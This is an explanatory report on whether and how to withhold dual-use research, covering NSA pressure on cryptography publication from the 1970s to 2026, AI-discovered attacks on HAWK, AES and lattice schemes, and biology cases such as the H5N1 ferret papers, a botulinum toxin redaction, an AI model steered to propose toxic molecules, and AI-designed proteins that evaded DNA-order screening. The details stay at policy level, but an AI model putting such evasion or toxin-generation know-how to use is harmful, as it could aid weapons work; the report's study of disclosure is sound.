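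The words "all data" in the Atomic Energy Act seem to make a weapon design secret as soon as a chatbot assembles it from public papers. It's less clear who would have broken the law, because the Act punishes people who disclose such data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country, and a company may not know what its model has told a user.

An American court has little power over a foreign archive. It can give orders to arXiv, which is an American non-profit, and it could forbid an American author to post a paper anywhere. But it has no direct power over HAL, the French national archive, or over a French author who found the same result independently. The US government would have to persuade the French government to act under European rules before readers made copies.

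So for most dual-use AI results, American officials have to rely largely on persuasion, as the National Security Agency has done with cryptographers.

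## What happened when the NSA tried to limit publication in cryptography, then and now?

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. In the 1980s it got academics to show it some of their papers before publication, but it never controlled what they published. It has had more success with AI companies in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding weaknesses they found in cryptography in everyday use, and unnamed sources say the agency has asked AI companies to pause the research itself.

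### A letter and a secrecy order

Until the 1970s, most serious American work on codes took place inside the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. A year later three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical public-key system that still protects much of the internet.

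In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an engineer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society he belonged to. He warned that authors who presented cryptographic research at its conferences might be breaking weapons export rules, because foreigners would hear the talks. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found out that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later agreed.

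The letter had no legal force and led to no prosecutions, but it worried people. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman more easily than his students, so at a conference that October he presented their papers while they stood beside him in silence. The RSA team, which had offered free copies of its paper to readers of *Scientific American*, stopped sending them out for months while lawyers checked the rules.

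George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and in April 1978 the patent office ordered him to keep it secret or risk two years in prison. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a mistake by his staff.

Inman then argued his case in public, which was unusual for a head of the NSA. He accepted that businesses needed encryption, but he thought unrestricted publication would do serious damage. A published attack might work on American codes. It might also show a foreign government that its own codes were weak, and the NSA would lose a source of intelligence if that government replaced them.

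The second worry doesn't fit the timing model, in which harm falls as defenders finish their repairs. Those repairs can themselves harm an agency that reads other countries' messages, by making the messages harder to read.

### The review that authors could ignore

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group at the NSA's request. The group included mathematicians, computer scientists, university leaders and the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as it could without revealing secrets.

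An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could also ignore the process and publish.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that even voluntary review would discourage people from working on cryptography, just as banks and other civilian users were starting to depend on it. He thought the NSA should protect its position by doing better research than everyone else.

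Researchers had sent the NSA roughly 200 papers by the mid-1980s, and it objected to fewer than ten. Authors changed or withdrew most of those. The low number might mean that few of the papers were dangerous. But the NSA also had a reason to let some worrying papers through without comment, because by objecting it would show authors which ideas it thought were important.

The scheme faded as cryptography grew into an ordinary academic subject. Researchers founded an international association in 1982 and met at yearly conferences, and many of the best worked outside the United States. Some American authors sent their papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, which left the agency little chance to stop the papers from spreading.

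Two later cases show how hard it had become to control publication. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by three Israeli researchers, who had already described their work to audiences in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on two new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently beside Hellman. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. By then the agency was relying more on export licensing, which Bernstein challenged in the 1990s.

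### Two secrets that other people found

Inman's side could point to discoveries that governments had successfully kept quiet. Two are now public, and their results were quite different.

The first is public-key cryptography. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, described the idea in a secret report in 1970. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a method that is essentially RSA, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman later published. Academics rediscovered the idea within seven years and each of the working methods within about four.

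GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It's hard to find much benefit from the secrecy, because GCHQ seems to have made little or no use of the invention before the academics published theirs, and after that the secrecy mostly hid who had been first. Publishing in 1973 could have given the public secure communication with strangers a few years earlier, but the Soviet Union would have had it too.

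The second secret was kept longer and had a greater effect. In 1974 a team at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a general way to attack ciphers by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted versions. The team was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard for civilian use. IBM strengthened DES against the attack and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique quiet. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

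Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published the same technique in 1990. DES resisted it surprisingly well. Other ciphers didn't, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had introduced in 1987 without knowing about the danger.

The silence about differential cryptanalysis therefore protected DES users for about 16 years and may have helped the NSA read other people's messages, but designers who didn't know about the technique kept building weak ciphers. The silence also fed a suspicion that the NSA had hidden a back door in DES, because IBM couldn't explain some of its design choices. DES had the secret fix built in before people started using it, but a flaw in something already in use can rarely be fixed in secret.

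These cases may make rediscovery look more common than it is. We know about them because outsiders found the same things, and results that nobody has rediscovered are probably still secret.

### July 2026: attacks on a candidate and a weakened cipher

The first important AI results of 2026 caused little conflict because nobody's security depended on what they attacked. HAWK, the signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview weakened in July, was a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards. NIST wants more post-quantum schemes, meaning ones that would survive an attack by a large quantum computer. Such a computer could break RSA and most other public-key systems now in use, but nobody has built one yet.

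HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported that the model found, developed and checked its attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The fall from 2^64 to 2^38 applies only to HAWK-256, the small version. For the larger versions, the estimated work fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, according to The Hacker News (2026), which is still far too much work to carry out. But restoring the lost security would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal, and its team withdrew it from the competition.

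The AES result was further from any practical use. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

Anthropic warned HAWK's designers and gave advance copies to the US government and some companies. It could then publish everything, including code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, without giving criminals anything to use. The competition is meant to find flaws before deployment. In an earlier round, researchers completely broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

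The AES attack was harder to check than to find. The model took about a week to discover it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Such a delay could matter a lot for a dangerous result, because a company needs to warn defenders quickly, but a false warning about a cipher that billions of people use would also do damage.

Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. It said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

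### November: two weeks of private review

On 16 November Anthropic privately shared new results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, with several cryptographers. Some problems about these grids seem very hard even for quantum computers, so NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards on them, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. A flaw in these standards would be serious, because governments and companies are moving to them to escape the weaknesses of the old ones.

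The secret was not well kept. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) described about ten days of rumours. On 26 November, *Nature* published a story speculating about a breakthrough. Someone then posted a link to the new website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement. The group had been set up to give calm advice, but people took its existence as evidence of a disaster.

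Anthropic released four papers on 30 November. CIRG welcomed the research the same day in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and recommended that everyone continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice puzzles in quasi-polynomial time, which describes how quickly the work grows as the puzzle gets bigger. In a simplified version, the work for a puzzle of size n is n raised to the power log₂ n, which is 2^64 for size 256 and 2^81 for size 512. If the work were instead 2^n, the same doubling would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. So making the puzzle bigger adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

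The real algorithm has a far larger exponent than this simple formula. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation than that and are already infeasible. The two standards also keep the relevant size at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the slower growth doesn't directly imply a weakness.

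Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached the same conclusion for the security company Trail of Bits. Neither assessment guarantees that the standards will stay safe. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical. It therefore advised designers to combine systems that rest on different mathematics and to make each one easy to replace.

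Knodel thinks everyone should have waited patiently for the disclosure. The two weeks of private review were valuable because they gave readers an expert assessment along with the papers. But rumours grew meanwhile, and the result turned out to be safe to publish. Two days of review might have caused less alarm, although 21 busy experts (a figure from KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie*, 2026) may not have been able to check four difficult papers that fast.

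KIberblick, a German site about AI, wrote on 1 December that publication had ended the rumours. The NSA started new ones the next day.

### December: a warning without details

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day.

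None of them named the affected systems, so engineers looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. The agency had told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Elliptic curves do the same jobs as RSA with smaller keys.

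Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Valsorda had noticed that the NSA still accepted RSA and a larger curve for some purposes, but Hurst pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had recommended those too, so the new list might have looked the same without any discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that none of the listed methods are approved for these systems anyway, and that the NSA doesn't call them broken in the guidance.

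Other people had more information but couldn't share it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that the company had been "briefed on something". Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, but he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

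To a cryptographer, a system is broken once an attack takes clearly less computation than the system's designers promised. A 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps to break. A hypothetical attack that took 2^100 steps would break the curve by this standard, since it would need 268 million times fewer steps. It would still require more computation than almost anyone could carry out. So Schneier's source and the agencies could both be right.

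NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published a short statement on 3 December that also named no algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the most useful technical information was coming from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, while the independent experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy.

He feared that panic would lead to a rushed and expensive migration in which important systems would fail. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also urged calm and said people were reading too much into the warning.

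On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and had nothing to do with the lattice papers or NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They gave no date for releasing the rest, which makes this more open-ended than the usual coordinated disclosure.

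Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Changing systems that quickly costs them money, which is good evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously.

### What do we know only from unnamed sources?

The claim that the research has stopped comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Neither the government nor the companies have publicly confirmed it.

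*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that the agency made the request before the November rumours began. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. A Reuters report then described proposals for much wider rules (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026).

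| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| How bad are the weaknesses? | They affect some cryptography in use but are no immediate threat | The labs haven't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power |
| Has research stopped? | Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause | Google almost stopped in November, OpenAI has paused, and Anthropic has been on hold since October |
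| Who will be allowed to do it? | No government rule yet | The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive work |
| Who sees findings first? | The companies reported these findings to the government and consulted it on disclosure | The NSA is considering a requirement that it get a first look at significant findings |
| What can customers do? | Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography | The NSA is considering limits on commercial users |

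The request is probably real. Several news organisations reported it, and the companies didn't deny it when they had the chance. The details of the pauses are less certain. Reuters' two sources said all three companies had stopped, while VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters also couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

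Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming part of the story when he said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about such research, including "who sees what when". But in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited an argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies may accept the government's authority but dislike how it is using it.

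### What has changed since 1981?

In 1981 the researchers whose papers the NSA wanted to see were scattered across universities, and many needed little more than pencil and paper for their work. The most powerful results now come from a few American companies with expensive models. That makes it much easier to ask for results to be withheld, as it was with the fission papers in 1940.

It also makes the NSA more dependent on outsiders. In the 1970s the agency was probably years ahead of academics on many subjects, as differential cryptanalysis suggests. In 2026 the companies brought the discoveries to the agency. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

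The people who would need to make repairs have changed even more. Few civilians used encryption in 1981, and Inman didn't want foreign governments to improve theirs. Now almost every phone, bank and website needs encryption. The NSA is publicly urging a repair, and replacement standards such as ML-KEM already exist. Companies can install ML-KEM without knowing how the attack on the old system works, so withholding the attack method slows the repair less than it would for an ordinary software bug.

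The repair will still take years. Matishak and Martin reported that an order President Trump signed in June requires the most important systems to change how they agree on keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. NIST has promised a faster schedule.

Rediscovery has probably become much quicker. Academics took several years to rediscover GCHQ's work and 16 years to rediscover IBM's. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months, although they didn't say whether they had found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead. But a Chinese laboratory that is 90 days behind in general ability won't necessarily find this particular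 weakness in 90 days.

If somebody else finds the method in December 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished their migration about six months earlier. An organisation that waits until the end of 2030 to migrate would be exposed for three years, and one that waits until the end of 2035 for eight. Publishing the method now would lengthen each exposure by a year and expose the two companies too. So delaying publication helps nearly everyone, but organisations that migrate slowly would still be exposed.

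### Should researchers keep looking for weaknesses?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use and defenders need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument.

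Cryptographers can't prove that most of their systems are secure. They trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so attacks that nobody is allowed to try can't add to that trust. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories, or one country, can contain a mathematical discovery. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers made the same argument about open testing long before her company existed.

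The timing of the migration makes her case stronger. Organisations everywhere are about to replace old systems, which people have attacked for decades, with newer ones. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the NSA's advice surprised him, partly because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, the best time to find it is before billions of devices depend on it. A pause on all cryptography research would stop people from using the best American models to look for it during those months.

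CIRG asked AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Results from failed attacks are some of the most useful information for anyone choosing a new system, and publishing them usually carries little risk. A rule that let the NSA see "significant findings" first might not cover failed attacks, but under a general pause nobody would produce these results at all.

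Two other critics stress that the restrictions would apply only in the United States. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans couldn't, and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

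Delaying publication can help even if rivals eventually find the method themselves, because many important systems can change in as little as six months. A rival may also not know where to look, and posting the paper on an open archive would show every government and criminal gang at once. This is a good reason to withhold the method, and Goldwasser would probably accept it.

One reason to stop looking for attacks, though a weaker one, is that a working attack could be stolen from the company that develops it. Officials apparently asked for a pause partly because they feared China would steal the research. Restricting the work to a small, well-guarded team would reduce that risk while allowing some testing to continue, which is roughly what the NSA reportedly wants after the pause. Choosing the team would be difficult because US AI companies employ many foreign cryptographers. One of Reuters'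 sources said that some of them might lose access to their own work if it were classified, a problem Davida did not have with his patent application.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching to a new system protects only messages sent afterward, so an attack on the old system could stay dangerous long after everyone has migrated. Officials could use that to justify keeping the attack secret for decades. But every month of delay in migrating gives adversaries more messages to record, so the public warning was valuable even without any details.

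The warning could have named the affected systems. Engineers could then have replaced those first, instead of guessing whether Valsorda's reading or Hurst's was right. Naming them would also have shown attackers where to search, but many attackers have presumably read the same guesses. By early December, the secrecy still protected the method, but probably not the general direction.

The NSA is an awkward judge of how long such secrets should last because it both protects systems and breaks into them. If it sees every new attack first, it can help defenders prepare or use the attack on foreign systems before they are repaired. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks that process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. In 1981 an author could appeal to a panel on which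 the NSA's appointees were a minority, but nobody has reported a similar panel among the proposals of 2026.

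## What did redacting or withholding papers achieve in biology and chemistry?

In biology, withholding details has had few clear successes. The best-known attempt delayed two papers on bird flu by about six months. In another case, secrecy helped a false alarm about a toxin last more than a year. Researchers who use AI in biology and chemistry have since tried narrower restrictions, including a way for vetted scientists to see withheld data. No such arrangement existed in the bird flu case.

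### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry. Nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

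Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out to answer that question. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

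The NIH didn't realise that the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, then reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was worried about bioterrorism. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that it also feared full publication would lead more laboratories to work on these viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

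The government had no power to enforce the request, but both journals agreed to wait. About 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also paused this kind of work for a year.

### Why did nobody build a list of trusted readers?

The board knew that some flu researchers and health officials would need the missing details, so it urged the government to create a secure way of sharing them. The government never did, partly because NSDD-189, the Reagan directive, treated research as either open or classified. Classifying these papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in an unclassified setting, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains.

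Restricting the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Under an international agreement, countries that share flu virus samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. If the United States had decided who could read the results, some of those countries might have stopped sending samples.

Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, thought that sharing redacted data only with selected readers was unworkable. He asked who would hold the data, who would decide which people could see them, and how a university could keep them confidential. He also argued that redaction stops other scientists from checking a result. The journal decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

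Without a list of trusted readers, redaction would have kept the details not only from terrorists but also from the health laboratories that watch for dangerous strains.

### Twelve votes to six

In February 2012, experts convened by the WHO recommended publishing both papers in full. The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications.

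According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers wouldn't enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the viruses described didn't seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The majority had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise a threatening strain, and worried that redaction would damage international cooperation.

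The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that health officials could do much with the information soon, because surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious flu before it spread. One dissenter later complained to the NIH that the review process was flawed.

All 18 voters had the same paper and could question its authors, yet they disagreed about whether it would help an attacker. A volunteer moderator with a minute per paper would be unlikely to settle it.

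*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### What did the six months change?

The delay improved the papers, because both teams clarified what their viruses could and couldn't do. It also gave the US government a reason to fix its oversight. The day before the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The NIH checked 785 projects and found ten that raised concern, seven of them on flu.

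The delay probably did little for defenders. Six months is too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine, and most of the laboratories that might have used the time to improve surveillance didn't have the details. Anyone who followed the news from Malta already knew the most important fact, that bird flu could become airborne in mammals. The delay kept the full methods out of print during those months, but there is no public evidence that anyone was waiting to misuse them.

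### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted a say over Fouchier's paper. Officials saw an export licence as the only tool they had, according to a timeline from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). European rules exempt basic research, but officials argued that this work was applied.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

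Erasmus Medical Center then sued to overturn the licence requirement. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing to sue about. As a result, no appeals court has decided whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for it.

Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists who object should go to court before they apply for a licence. He added that a paper in a Dutch journal wouldn't formally need one, even though it might spread around the world within minutes. The Dutch academy of sciences had proposed an independent commission to advise researchers on such cases. The government rejected the proposal in 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise.

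### A toxin that nobody else could test

In 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at California's public health department reported the first new type in more than 40 years of botulinum toxin, a bacterial product that is the most poisonous substance known. The team had found it in a sample from a sick baby and concluded that the available antitoxins didn't work against it. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed, Scientific American reported.

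The redaction seems sensible, since it warned doctors without revealing the recipe. But Arnon also kept the bacteria from the people who could have tested the antitoxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, asked for a sample in 2011 and didn't receive it until January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). An NIH official who had tried to get a sample wrote that he was ready to "declare defeat".

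The department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, then admitted that they hadn't.

Academics had no more success. Andreas Rummel, who studied botulinum toxin in Germany, asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search online for Iran and the toxin. Rummel thought even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote to the journal that nobody could properly evaluate the discovery without access to the materials.

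Once the CDC had the bacteria, its scientists found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. Government scientists published the sequence that December. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's tests, told CIDRAP that the California scientists might have used an older and weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

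The secrecy rested on a mistake that another laboratory could have found much earlier. In the timing model, Arnon's caution delayed the start of repairs. If the alarm had been correct, this delay would have had worse consequences, because the CDC would have lost more than two years in which to look for a better antitoxin.

Paul Keim, who had once chaired the US biosecurity board, still thought the journal had been right to redact the paper, but he argued that the authors should have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified laboratories. A neutral third party could hold such data, or the restriction could expire on a fixed date, so that nobody could use security as an excuse to hold back competitors. One of the paper's reviewers had suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything, once there was a treatment.

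### What happened to papers that came out in full?

In 2005 scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, and described how they had reconstructed the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. Critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* recounts that reviewers considered the risks in both cases and ultimately supported publication.

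The 1918 influenza work let other scientists run the kind of test that Arnon's secrecy delayed. *Pandemic 2009 H1N1 vaccine protects against 1918 Spanish influenza virus* (Medina et al., 2010) found that the 2009 vaccine protected mice against the 1918 virus.

No attack is publicly known to have drawn on either paper. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because the risk can grow after publication. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) points out that the 1918 sequence becomes easier to misuse as more people gain the ability to make viruses. The journal could publish the botulinum sequence later if withholding it proved to be a mistake, but nobody can withdraw the 1918 sequence.

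### How often do journals turn down dangerous papers?

In 2003, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, 32 journal editors agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits, but they have rarely had to do so. Rappert (2014) collected figures from two large publishers in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, and Campbell gave the National Academies more recent figures for *Nature*.

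| Publisher | Papers submitted | Papers singled out | Rejected over misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, sample from after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | not given | 6 | 0 |

At the American Society for Microbiology's journals, software searches each paper for worrying words, and reviewers answer questions about possible misuse. An editor-in-chief examines anything they flag and can pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the US biosecurity board. Yet by February 2023 the journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, according to Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*. They had published some papers with an accompanying editorial.

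Dangerous papers may be rare, but editors may also fail to recognise them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told the National Academies that neither reviewers nor editors have the right training. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals, of which 155 replied and only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". Hurst and Bobier have since found policies at roughly half of the leading life science journals they examined, but at only 22% of the AI journals.

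Preprints make it harder for a journal to withhold a paper. Fouchier's paper stayed unpublished in early 2012 because *Science* agreed to wait, but today an author could post such a paper on an archive in the meantime. If the journal then rejected it, that would do little to keep it from readers. bioRxiv checks whether a paper could cause harm, but other archives may not. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis which found that only 68% of preprint servers screened papers in any way before posting them.

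medRxiv's history shows how hard it is to set a fixed rule. It used to decline papers on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, it began accepting work on that virus, because doctors and scientists needed to learn about new variants quickly.

In September 2025 the WHO discussed the problem with publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. The summary of WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* lists "alternative publication routes" among the weaknesses. Smith and Sandbrink recommend checking for danger while scientists are still planning an experiment.

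### US policy after the 2025 order

The US government also concentrates on that earlier stage, mainly by attaching conditions to its funding. Under the 2012 policy, an agency that funded worrying research had to agree with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk, and the plan could cover how they would publish. If the plan wasn't enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it.

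In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, until a new policy was in place. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life science research for up to five years.

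The order governs which experiments go ahead, mostly those the government funds. It doesn't give officials a general power to stop a paper. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) proposes that governments, publishers and funders agree on criteria for redacting methods and give vetted researchers access to high-risk data. Both ideas were already under discussion during the H5N1 dispute.

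### The 40,000 molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small American company used its AI model to search for poisons. The company normally steered the model away from toxic molecules when looking for medicines. To prepare for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers steered it toward toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons that hadn't been in its training data.

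The researchers published that finding but withheld the molecules, and they set up no process for applying to see them. They didn't make any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction.

Keeping the list of molecules secret probably harmed defenders little. They could act on the warning about what such models can do without seeing any particular molecule, although a laboratory that develops detectors might have found the list useful. But the secrecy may not have hindered attackers much either, because similar software and data were already public. The researchers who generated the molecules admitted that "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". Someone with such a list would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the chemical, which is much harder than finding a candidate on a computer.

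The researchers suggested that developers offer such models through an API, so that they can see who is using them and cut off anyone who misuses them. That would control access to the tool that produces the lists, at least for models that aren't already public.

### Withheld data that people can apply for

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from that software. The team, led by Microsoft, used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and found that the software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers, so it didn't show which variants would function.

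The researchers treated this as coordinated disclosure. They privately warned officials and the makers of the screening software, and the makers improved their products before the details came out. Afterwards the software caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. This is probably the clearest success for restricted publication in biology. It had two advantages that the flu and toxin cases lacked: only a few groups had to make the repair, and they could do it by updating software.

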